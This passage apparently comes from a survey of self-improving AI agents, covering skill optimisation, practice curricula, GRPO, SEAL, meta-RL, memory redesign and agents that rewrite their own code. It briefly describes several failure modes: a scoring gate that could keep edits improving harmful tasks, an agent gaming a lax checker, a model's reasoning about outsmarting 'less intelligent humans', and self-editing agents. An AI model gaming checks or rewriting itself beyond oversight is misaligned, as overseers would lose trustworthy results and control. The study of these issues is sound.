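| Skill∞ with its revised procedure | 60.7% |

Skill∞ leads the curated skills by 4.3 points, mostly because of the five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92% and the curated skills 40%. Without those tasks, the lead would be about 1.3 points. The curated skills did better in cybersecurity, science and finance. These scores are hard to compare with those in other papers, partly because SkillsBench has changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes.

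In Skill∞, the optimizing agent gets much more information than a pass or a fail. Its instructions tell it to read the test code for the training tasks, and it can also consult their reference solutions. The expense agent would have the same kind of information if it could read finance's checking software and a correctly completed report for a similar bill.

The training tasks come from *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which generated a practice variant of each test task. The variants had different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject, but kept the same structure and form of output. Skill∞ then wrote a separate skill for each of the 83 tasks. The result therefore shows that a skill can still help when the data changes, but not that it helps with an unfamiliar kind of work.

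Even this small step can fail. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the practice task was filling in a medical intake form and the test was filling in a court form. SkillEvolver learned to leave a field empty if the case description didn't mention it. That was right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that must be ticked "no" by default. The agent passed all four attempts without the skill and failed all five with it. A second round of revision reinforced the rule because the agent was still practising on the medical form.

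Tao and colleagues don't state which tasks produced the validation scores that Skill∞'s agent used to compare candidates. These could have been test tasks, since SkillEvolver's dataset uses "validation" for its test tasks. If any were, the 60.7% would include some of the luck described above. The agent also practised revising its procedure on a task about exporting a 3D scene, which appears to be among the 83 test tasks. One task can change the overall result by at most 1.2 points, but the paper doesn't list the other tasks the agent practised on.

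### Human review

An automatic gate keeps any edit that raises the score, even if the score measures the wrong thing. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a test in which SkillOpt's score rewarded success at harmful tasks, so an edit that made the agent better at them could pass the gate. A person who reads the edit can object to its purpose, and could also notice that following the spreadsheet rule means ignoring a request for formulas, which no score on that benchmark would reveal.

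Human review is feasible when the changes are few and short. SkillOpt logs whether it applied or skipped each edit, and a person could read one of its final skills in a few minutes. Tao and colleagues recommend that, before deploying an optimized skill, people check what it does and when an agent will load it. This check matters because an agent may run a skill's scripts without asking the user.

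In a deployed product, the signal for a change often comes from user complaints, which don't include validation tasks. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, published in August 2026, describes how the software company Warp turned one-off user feedback into a self-improvement loop for its agents. Because the account comes from Warp and the supplier of its models, it is better evidence that such loops are in use than that they improve agents.

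For the expense agent, the model could submit the city tax rule for human review, together with the rejected reports that prompted it. Someone in finance would then approve, narrow or refuse the rule before it reaches the live skill. That person may know that some cities charge no tax, which the rejected reports might not show. But a reviewer can also approve a rule that looks sensible but does harm. Piao and colleagues' judge was a model, so its errors don't show how well people would do. Still, it judged single edits poorly, which is a reason to give the reviewer test results as well as the text of the change.

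## Choosing practice tasks and training on the results

The expense agent learns about a form only when an employee needs it, so it makes its first mistakes on real reports. It could instead practise on invented bills in a test copy of the finance system, much as Voyager and SkillWeaver practise on tasks they propose themselves. Practice gives an agent more experience than its users would. With enough of this experience, developers can train the model itself instead of only adding to the agent's notes.

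An agent that plans its own practice has to find something it can't yet do, turn that into a task of suitable difficulty, attempt the task and check the result.

### SimSkill: practising on a traffic simulator

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimSkill*, built an agent that practises with SUMO, an open-source program that simulates road traffic. Each round has four steps:

1. A curriculum agent reads the list of skills, an index of knowledge pages and the record of failed tasks. It looks for a gap and proposes a task that is new and useful but within reach.
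2. An action agent gets up to ten relevant skills and pages, writes scripts, runs them in SUMO and repairs any errors.
3. A critic checks whether the results can be reproduced and whether they support the action agent's claims. If it rejects them, a new action agent tries again with the critic's comments, up to three attempts in all.
4. Whether or not the task succeeded, a model decides if the episode contains anything reusable, and adds or revises skills and pages.

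Some of the gaps were subtle. For example, the memory held several methods for working out drivers' origins and destinations from traffic counts, but they all took the positions of the counting stations as given. So the curriculum agent proposed a task about where to put the stations.

A gap in the memory can also mislead the agent. The memory held nothing about bike sharing, so the curriculum agent concluded that SUMO couldn't simulate it. The action agent tried three times to confirm this, but each time the critic found that SUMO could do what the action agent had reported as impossible. The agent saved no skill, but it wrote a page about what SUMO supports. For the rest of the session, it checked the documentation before assuming that SUMO lacked a feature. It lost this habit when the session ended, because SimSkill can't save changes to its rules for choosing tasks.

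In about 80 hours, the library grew from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages. Liu and colleagues then froze it and tested three models on two sets of 40 held-out tasks, the second harder than the first. They ran each model with SimSkill and with only Claude Code, the harness SimSkill runs on. With SimSkill, Qwen3.7-Max solved 23 tasks instead of 13 on the first set and two instead of none on the second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 34 to 38 on the first set and from 19 to 27 on the second. GLM-5.2 solved one task fewer with SimSkill on the first set and the same number on the second.

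Memory accounts for most of the gain on the first set. With the critic and retries but an empty memory, Qwen3.7-Max solved 16 tasks, so about seven of its ten extra tasks came from memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 34 with an empty memory, the same as its baseline, but its gain of four tasks out of 40 could be luck. Memory didn't reliably save money. The median cost of a task rose from $1.03 to $1.84 for Qwen3.7-Max, but fell by about 31% for GLM-5.2, which solved no more tasks than before.

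Claude Opus 5 did most of the practising but was not one of the three tested models, so some of the gain may come from a strong model's knowledge reaching other models through the library. Testing Claude Opus 5 with and without its own library would show more directly whether an agent benefits from its own practice. Claude Opus 5 also judged the final results, but it reran the simulations to do so, and a second judge agreed that SimSkill improved the average quality of the work on the harder set.

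### Why practice needs a reliable checker

Suppose the test copy of the finance system accepts any report whose lines add up to the receipt. The expense agent can then pass every practice task by entering the whole hotel bill as lodging, and it will do the same on real reports. An invented task may also be impossible, so an agent that fails it can't tell whether a mistake was the reason. A good checker doesn't help if the harness skips it. During SimSkill's development, the process often ended when the action agent reported success, before the critic had seen the work, so unchecked results could reach the memory.

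One way to avoid impossible tasks is to find a solution before writing the task. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lets a model explore an environment without a set task. A model then reads the trajectory and writes a task that those actions would solve, along with a reference solution. The harness replays the solution and discards the task if it fails. When the agent later attempts the task, a model judges the attempt against the reference solution. The replay shows that the steps can be carried out, but the judge can still accept a bad attempt.

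*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids a model judge by using puzzles that Python can check. One model both writes and solves the puzzles, each of which involves a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program give a certain output, or write a program that fits several input–output pairs, some of them hidden. Python computes all the outputs for the puzzles the model writes, so the answer key is correct by construction. The harness rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs across two runs.

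To keep the puzzles at a useful difficulty, the solver attempts each one several times. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the model's reward for writing the puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a puzzle earns a reward of 0.875 if the solver gets it right once, 0.5 if it gets it right four times, and 0 if it always or never solves it. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to puzzles that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

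Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected, but that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, not the coding version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it reached 46.8, which is 1.8 points below that model. So from the same starting model, training on the model's own puzzles worked nearly as well as training on 57,000 curated problems.

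Learning to write better puzzles contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve puzzles, it scored 45.4. Variety in the puzzles mattered more, as the model scored 43.3 when trained only to predict outputs. Larger models gained more, with a 3-billion-parameter model improving by 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter one by 13.2. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, and in one case its reasoning included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that this training still needs human oversight, even though it doesn't use human-written tasks.

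Absolute Zero trains a model to give one answer per puzzle, which is simpler than training an agent that takes dozens of actions. Results in most real environments are also harder to check than the output of a Python function.

### Training on the consequences of actions

The most direct way to put experience into the weights is supervised training on trajectories. These can come from experts or from the agent's own successful attempts. Training minimises

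$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ chooses the recorded action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. An action to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. Lowering the loss therefore makes the recorded actions more likely.

An agent trained this way on expert trajectories never learns what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add that information. At each step of an expert's trajectory, the model proposes a few other actions, and the harness carries them out and records the results. Nobody scores these results. Zhang and colleagues use them in two ways:

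- In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message that follows an invalid date. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual.
- In self-reflection, the model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the action. For example, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the model proposes a $30 red one. The explanation points out that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget.

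Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, and world modelling and self-reflection both beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, imitation scored 47.3% on WebShop, world modelling 58.6% and self-reflection 58.2%. On a travel-planning benchmark, where plans must meet many constraints, imitation scored 17.2%, world modelling 25.0% and self-reflection 32.2%. On ALFWorld tasks that differed from the training tasks, world modelling raised the same model's score from 63.3% to 78.1%, a bigger gain than on familiar tasks. On a set of WebArena tasks, no model of this size scored above 8.5%, which is too low to be useful in practice.

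The recorded consequences seem essential. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. The consequences also reduce the need for expert demonstrations. On WebShop, the new methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them.

They still need some demonstrations and an environment where the agent can return to an earlier point and try something else. The expense agent couldn't submit four versions of a real report to see which errors came back. Self-reflection also assumes that the expert's action was the best one. With more alternatives, some would also have succeeded, and the explanations become less useful.

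### Reinforcement learning from groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning needs no expert, only a score for each attempt. In GRPO, the method that GEPA competed against, the agent attempts the same task $G$ times and receives rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$. The group-relative advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the expense agent files a practice bill eight times, and the test system accepts two of the attempts. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each rejected one has $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. Training makes the actions in the two accepted attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If the system had accepted six of the eight, each accepted attempt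 would have an advantage of about 0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. If it had accepted all eight or none, every reward would equal the mean, and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

GRPO limits how far a single group can move the model. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

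Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a successful attempt by more than 20% brings no further benefit. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself.

All actions in an attempt share one advantage, so training on an accepted attempt makes its pointless detours more likely along with its useful steps. Zhai and colleagues address this by having a model label each step good or bad and combining those labels with the score for the whole attempt. The labels can be wrong in the same way as other judgements made in hindsight.

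### SkillRL: training the model while its library grows

*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with a skill library that changes during training. Each skill has a name, a principle and a condition for when to apply it, but no code, which makes it more like a lesson.

A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, first attempts a range of tasks, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, turns the successes and failures into 55 skills. o3 then writes worked examples that use these skills, and Qwen learns from them through supervised fine-tuning. Next comes reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which Qwen attempts each task eight times with relevant skills in its prompt. The harness periodically measures the success rate on each type of task. When a rate is below 40%, o3 reads the failures and adds or refines skills. The library contains 100 skills by the end of training.

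| Method, all with Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Reflexion, no training | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| ExpeL, no training | 46.3% | 11.2% |
| GRPO without skills | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| SkillRL, library fixed after the start | 84.4% | 70.3% |
| SkillRL, raw trajectories instead of skills | 61.7% | 50.2% |
| SkillRL, no worked examples | 65.2% | 46.5% |

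Growing the library during training added 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop. The worked examples mattered much more. Without them, SkillRL did worse than GRPO with no skills, so a model this small apparently has to learn how to use skills before they help.

Xia and colleagues attribute the whole 12.3-point lead over GRPO on ALFWorld to the skills. But they took the GRPO scores from an earlier paper, and that baseline had no worked examples from o3, so some of the lead may come from imitating a stronger model. Ding and colleagues make the related point that if the only reward in such a system is success on the task, researchers can't tell from a higher score whether the skills or the model improved. Running the trained model with an empty skill library would help separate the two.

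### SEAL: learning to write training data

In the methods above, researchers decide what the training data should look like. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) has a model learn this for itself, using a system of two nested loops called SEAL. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A short training run on that text updates the weights, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The harness keeps the one for each passage that led to the best answers, and the model trains on writing self-edits like those. Zweiger and colleagues ran the outer loop twice. They had first tried GRPO, but found the training unstable.

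They tested Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. It learned either one passage at a time or 200 together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

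Training on the passage alone barely helped. With one passage, about half of the further improvement came from adding implications of any kind, and the other half came from learning to write better ones in the outer loop. With 200 passages, the outer loop added only 2.8 points.

SEAL can also choose training settings. For visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the self-edit specified settings such as the learning rate and whether to create extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids. After the outer loop, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test had only eight puzzles, all chosen because a small model could solve them with suitable settings. Settings designed by people led to correct answers on all eight.

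Zweiger and colleagues also gave SEAL a stream of passages and updated the weights after each one. Accuracy on earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated, though it didn't collapse. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. SEAL's training doesn't reward the model for keeping old knowledge, and they suggest penalising forgetting in future versions.

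The outer loop uses a lot of compute because the harness has to train and test a model to score each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round on the SQuAD passages needed 750 of these runs and took about six hours on two H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, so SEAL depends on a checker too.

SEAL changes only part of its update rule. The model supplies training data and settings, and a fixed procedure applies them, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out. In the SEAL experiments, the model learned from text and puzzles that people gave it, not from its own actions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that an agent could write a self-edit after each interaction, but they didn't test this.

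### Changing the weights or keeping text

Liu and colleagues argue that accumulated experience is better stored as text than in weights, because people can read text, correct it, trace it to evidence and give it to another model. They didn't train a model for comparison, so their results don't show which works better. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the more limited claim that, in agents that write software, changes to control code are harder to attribute or undo than changes to stored text, and changes to weights are harder still.

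Training performed much better than methods without it in Xia and colleagues' tests. Plain GRPO reached 77.6% on ALFWorld, while the best method without training reached 46.3%. But these tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and a stronger one may make better use of written advice. Yin and colleagues' filtered hints brought the larger Qwen3.5-27B to 96.3% on ALFWorld without training, and in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GEPA's revised prompts beat GRPO on average with far fewer attempts.

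A written lesson takes effect sooner than training. The expense agent can use a new lesson on the next report, whereas SkillRL trained for 150 steps, or about 19,000 attempts if each step covered 16 tasks with eight attempts each. But a written lesson adds tokens to the prompt every time the agent reads it, and a trained habit doesn't. Training therefore makes more sense for a habit the agent needs thousands of times than for a rule that finance may change next month.

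Text is also easier to repair than weights. While practising with GPS data, SimSkill's agent reused an older script and found that it failed at negative longitudes. The repair changed only that script and its instructions. Developers can't edit a trained habit this way. They can restore a saved copy of the old weights or, if they kept the update in a separate adapter (a small set of added weights, like those SEAL trains), remove the adapter. Either way, they also lose anything useful the model learned in that training run.

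When a company replaces its model, it can keep the text, but the new model may not benefit from it, just as GLM-5.2 didn't. A weight update fits only the model it was trained for, so the company would have to repeat the training on the new model, though it could reuse the practice tasks and perhaps the trajectories.

An agent can also use text to produce better training data. AgentEvolver includes relevant lessons in the prompt for some practice attempts. The harness removes these lessons from the record before training, so the model learns to act as if it had read them. If the expense agent trained this way, people could still read its notes, but correcting a note would no longer be enough to correct the habit the model had learned from it.

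## Learning how to learn across episodes

ReasoningBank writes every lesson using the same instructions, so if those instructions tend to produce narrow lessons, its lessons will keep tending to be narrow. Most of the systems described so far share this limit. Their notes, skills or weights change with experience, but people wrote the rule for updating them, and that rule stays the same however well or badly it works. SEAL and Skill∞ each let part of the rule change. The systems below go further. Some train the model that carries out the rule, some rewrite the rule, and one leaves a strong model to work out its own rule.

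### Two loops and two learning curves

Let $\phi$ stand for everything that decides how an update rule works, such as the instruction for writing lessons, the code that retrieves them, or the weights of the model that does the writing. Learning how to learn then takes two loops:

$$S_{t+1} = U_\phi(S_t, \tau_t, f_t), \qquad \phi_{k+1} = V(\phi_k, H_k)$$

The inner loop, on the left, runs after every episode and changes the agent state $S$. The outer loop, on the right, runs less often and changes $\phi$. It uses $H_k$, the record of a stretch of learning under $\phi_k$, including how much the agent's scores rose. The procedure $V$ is also an update rule, but in most systems people write it and it stays fixed. The outer loop has worked if an agent improves faster, or gets further, on unfamiliar tasks with $\phi_{k+1}$ than it would with $\phi_k$.

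A higher score doesn't show this. Suppose two expense agents meet the same new form, and the company tracks the share of reports that pass at the first attempt:

| Reports filed so far | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 63% | 66% | 69% |
| Agent B | 30% | 42% | 54% | 66% |

Agent A scores higher throughout the table, but Agent B learns four times as fast. If each kept improving at its current rate, B would overtake A after about 33 reports. A company with only thirty reports to file would do better with A. An outer loop that changed the agent from B to A would have raised every score in the table but made the agent learn more slowly.

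Comparing slopes can also mislead, because B had more easy mistakes left to fix. The cleanest test is still to compare two copies of one agent that differ only in $\phi$, on the same new tasks with the same budget. If the outer loop retrains the model, the copies may start with different scores, so a study also has to report their scores before they have any experience.

### Rewarding exploration

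Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt by itself. An attempt that fails but reveals how a form works earns nothing, so training discourages it. Meta-reinforcement learning also gives an attempt credit for the attempts that follow. If attempt $n$ of $N$ earns reward $g^{(n)}$, its return is

$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{m-n} g^{(m)}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later attempts count.

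Suppose the expense agent has two attempts at an unfamiliar form in a test system. It can enter its best guess, which passes 40% of the time. The system gives no reason for a rejection, so a second guess also passes 40% of the time. Or the agent can use its first attempt to try odd entries and find out which fields the form checks. That attempt passes only 10% of the time, but the next one passes 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a pass, and a second attempt only if the first one fails, the expected returns are

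$$\text{guess: } 0.4 + \gamma(0.6)(0.4) \qquad\qquad \text{explore: } 0.1 + \gamma(0.9)(0.9)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, where guessing beats exploring by 0.4 to 0.1. Exploring becomes better when $\gamma$ rises above about 0.53, and at $\gamma = 0.6$ it beats guessing by 0.586 to 0.544.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting point. After a failure, the model writes a reflection, and the harness adds the reflection and the failed trajectory to the next prompt, much as in Reflexion. Unlike Reflexion, LaMer also trains the model to write useful reflections, by rewarding each one according to the result of the next attempt. During testing, the weights stay fixed, and the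 model learns only from what is in its prompt.

The baseline was the same model trained with the same algorithm, a relative of GRPO, but on independent attempts. Both versions used 24 trajectories per task in each update. The tests were Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), MineSweeper and the simulated shop WebShop:

| Task and training | First attempt | Within three attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
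| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6% | 44.1% | 2.5 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% | 13.5 |
| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0% | 55.1% | 3.1 |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 74.4% | 30.3 |
| WebShop, ordinary | 73.4% | 75.2% | 1.8 |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8% | 89.1% | 21.3 |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, agents trained with LaMer succeeded less often on the first attempt than agents with ordinary training, but more often on later attempts, as in the worked example. Because the table separates the starting score from the gain, it is good evidence that training improved learning itself. For a task that allows only one attempt, such as buying a shirt, an agent with ordinary training would do better.

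The agent performed better with reflections in its prompt than with raw trajectories. It solved 56.4% of the Sokoban puzzles with only reflections and 34.8% with only trajectories. The corresponding figures were 80.5% and 69.5% for the MineSweeper boards, and 92.8% and 89.3% for the WebShop tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' tampering tests, by contrast, agents relied on raw records and often ignored lessons. Those agents had not been trained to learn from their own reflections, so training may be able to change this habit.

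Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer on tasks that differed from those in training. With more boxes or more mines, LaMer kept its lead, by about 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. On ALFWorld, they trained on four kinds of household chore and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involve cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involve placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. The ALFWorld results give only one success rate per kind of chore, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better first attempts and how much from faster learning.

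The comparison used equal numbers of trajectories, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because an agent can't start its second attempt until it has finished the first. All of the agent's learning also takes place within one task, so LaMer doesn't test whether a reflection on one shopping trip helps with the next.

### Training a model to manage its memory

*OPD-Evolver* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to learn across tasks. The agent keeps a memory of trajectories, short tips, skills and executable tools. For each task, a similarity search fetches candidate entries, and the model selects which ones to use. After the task, it writes new entries, and every 30 tasks it merges and deletes old ones. These steps make up the inner loop, and an outer loop trains the model to make these decisions better.

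A task's result doesn't reveal which memory helped, so OPD-Evolver compares tasks. For each memory $m$, it takes the tasks where the search found $m$, and compares the average result when the model selected it with the average when the model passed it over:

$$\hat{A}(m) = \sum_g \rho_g(m)\left(\bar{R}_g^{\text{selected}} - \bar{R}_g^{\text{passed over}}\right)$$

The sum runs over groups of similar tasks, and $\rho_g$ is the share of those searches in which the model selected $m$. Suppose a search finds a note about city tax for 20 hotel bills. The agent uses the note on 8 bills, of which 75% pass, and ignores it on the other 12, of which 50% pass. The value is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$. OPD-Evolver then multiplies this by a confidence factor, $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+8} \approx 0.67$, so that a memory with few uses counts for less. The value can still be misleading because the agent chooses when to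 use the note. If it tends to pick the note for simple bills, which are more likely to pass anyway, the value will be too high.

Training then uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets this hindsight, such as the value of each candidate memory or whether a newly written tip later proved useful, while the student gets only what an agent would have at the time. The student makes a decision, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. For the acting part, the student gets no memories and the teacher gets the useful ones, so some of what those memories contain ends up in the student's weights.

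The training data came from 7,000 tasks in sources separate from the main test benchmarks, and every memory system started those tests empty. With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, OPD-Evolver beat seven other memory systems on all ten sets of tasks. On operating-system tasks, it scored 65.0%, compared with 61.0% for the best rival and 52.5% for the same model without memory. But the rivals ran on the untrained model, so this comparison doesn't separate better learning from better acting.

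Results for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, help separate the two. The tasks here involve writing shell commands (Bash), solving security puzzles (CTF) and querying databases (SQL). Zhang and colleagues give the trained model's score without memory only as a gain of about 3 to 4 points over the untrained one, so that row is approximate:

| Model and memory | Bash | CTF | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no memory | 30.4% | 26.0% | 38.9% |
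| Untrained, OPD-Evolver's memory | 32.1% | 28.0% | 39.2% |
| Trained, no memory | 33–34% | 29–30% | 42–43% |
| Trained, OPD-Evolver's memory | 36.2% | 34.0% | 45.9% |

The untrained model gained 1.8, 2.0 and 0.3 points from the memory, while the trained model gained roughly 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 3 to 4. So training probably made the model better at learning from experience, but only by a few points, on sets of 100 to 314 tasks. About half of the total improvement came from the model acting better. The untrained model also gained 7 points on the security puzzles with ExpeL's memory and 6 on database queries with a system called EvolveR, so a different memory design could help as much as training did.

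### Redesigning the memory

No single memory design is likely to suit every kind of task. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MemEvolve*, therefore let a model search for one. They split a memory system into four parts, each a piece of code:

- Encode turns a trajectory into something worth keeping, such as a lesson or a tool.
- Store files it, for example in a database or a graph.
- Retrieve finds entries that fit the current task.
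- Manage merges, corrects and deletes entries.

In the inner loop, an agent starts with an empty memory and works through 60 tasks with one design. In the outer loop, the harness ranks the designs by success, cost and delay, and keeps the best. A model reads the best design's trajectories, looks for faults such as failed searches or useless summaries, and writes three new designs that may change any of the four parts. The search ran for three rounds.

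One search for a memory design began with a memory that could not take in new experience. The best design from the first round stored experience at four levels of detail and used a model to filter out irrelevant entries during retrieval. A later design also turned past work into reusable tools and periodically cleaned up its database.

Zhang and colleagues evolved the design on TaskCraft, a fairly easy benchmark of tool use, and then kept it fixed on three other benchmarks of web research. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini:

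| Memory | GAIA | xBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| Best of seven human designs on each benchmark | 69.7% | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| Evolved on TaskCraft | 73.3% | 74.0% | 74.7% |

This is close to a clean test because only the memory system changes, while the agent and tasks stay the same. The evolved design also worked with models that weren't used in the search. Kimi K2 rose from 52.4% to 69.4% on WebWalkerQA, though DeepSeek V3.2 gained only 2.9 points. On GAIA, the average task cost about the same with the evolved design as without memory ($0.085 and $0.086), but it took 693 seconds instead of 505.

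The comparison with human designs is less fair. MemEvolve used several hundred attempts to find its design, while the human designs had no such tuning. Some were also built for different tasks. ExpeL, for example, was designed for household chores and Wikipedia questions, and it did worse than no memory on all three benchmarks. A fairer comparison would use a human design tuned on the same TaskCraft tasks. The evolved design also beat the best human one by only 1.2 to 3.6 points.

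Final averages can't show whether the agent learned faster with the new design. *MemEvolve* also plots average accuracy over all the tasks so far, and these curves settle at a higher level for the evolved design, but any running average settles as more tasks enter it. Measuring the rate of learning would require comparing accuracy on early and late tasks, with the order shuffled so that the late ones aren't easier.

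### Evolving the way an agent revises its skills

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to skills by giving each version of a skill its own "meta-skill", a set of five instruction files. A model follows these files to diagnose a failure, choose which earlier edits to consult, decide how many candidates to try, propose an edit and carry it out. The model changes the skill every round and, every second round, uses the same five steps to rewrite the five files.

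The measure of a good meta-skill $m$ is its meta-productivity, the average improvement in the skills it produces. If skill $s$ has validation score $U(s)$, and $m$ leads to $K$ new versions $s'_1, \ldots, s'_K$, then

$$P(m \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(U(s'_k) - U(s)\big)\right]$$

A skill that scores 60% and produces versions at 62%, 57% and 67% has an estimated meta-productivity of 2 points. A skill at 70% whose versions all score 70% has a meta-productivity of zero. The second skill is better today, but the first may be more worth working on. Like the slope of a learning curve, the measure favours weak skills, which are easier to improve.

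To choose which skill to revise next, the system adds up three quantities:

$$1.0\,U + 0.5\,P + 0.25\,N, \qquad N = \frac{1}{1 + \text{times already chosen}}$$

With these weights, productivity has little effect on which skill is chosen. Choosing a skill once lowers its total by 0.125, and its new versions would have to improve by an average of 25 percentage points to offset that.

All tests used the model Gemma-4 31B, on document questions (OfficeQA), hard search questions (SealQA) and ALFWorld:

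| Method | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.8% | 29.2% | 92.3% |
| Fixed skill | 36.1% | 29.4% | 90.4% |
| Revised skill, fixed procedure | 48.9% | 37.2% | 92.3% |
| Revised skill, evolving procedure | 55.3% | 45.3% | 94.2% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the evolving procedure. But the version with the fixed procedure could try only one candidate per round, instead of the full system's three, and couldn't consult edits from other branches of the search. The extra candidates alone could account for some of the 6 to 8 points.

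Their experiments with parts removed make the result harder to interpret. Without advice on how many candidates to try, the system scored 35.6% on OfficeQA, and without access to other branches it scored 39.8%. Both are far below the 48.9% scored by the version that lacks both features and never changes its procedure. Perhaps an evolving procedure does harm unless all its parts are present, or scores may vary a lot from run to run. When the full system ran for six rounds instead of five, it also scored 48.9% on OfficeQA, so one extra round erased the whole advantage. With 24 rounds and less frequent rewrites of the procedure, it scored 39.8%.

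The held-out questions also test the skill, not the procedure that produced it. The evolved instructions for diagnosing failures on OfficeQA might help an agent learn a new kind of work, or they might contain only advice about documents. To find out, one could freeze the five evolved files, use them to improve the original skill on a different benchmark, and compare the results with those from the original five files over the same number of candidates.

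### Agents that edit their own code

An agent that can write software can also edit the program it runs on. In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Real agents can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test instead.

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains one simple coding agent. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
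2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The harness tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is low. A feature that doesn't help yet may be useful to a descendant.

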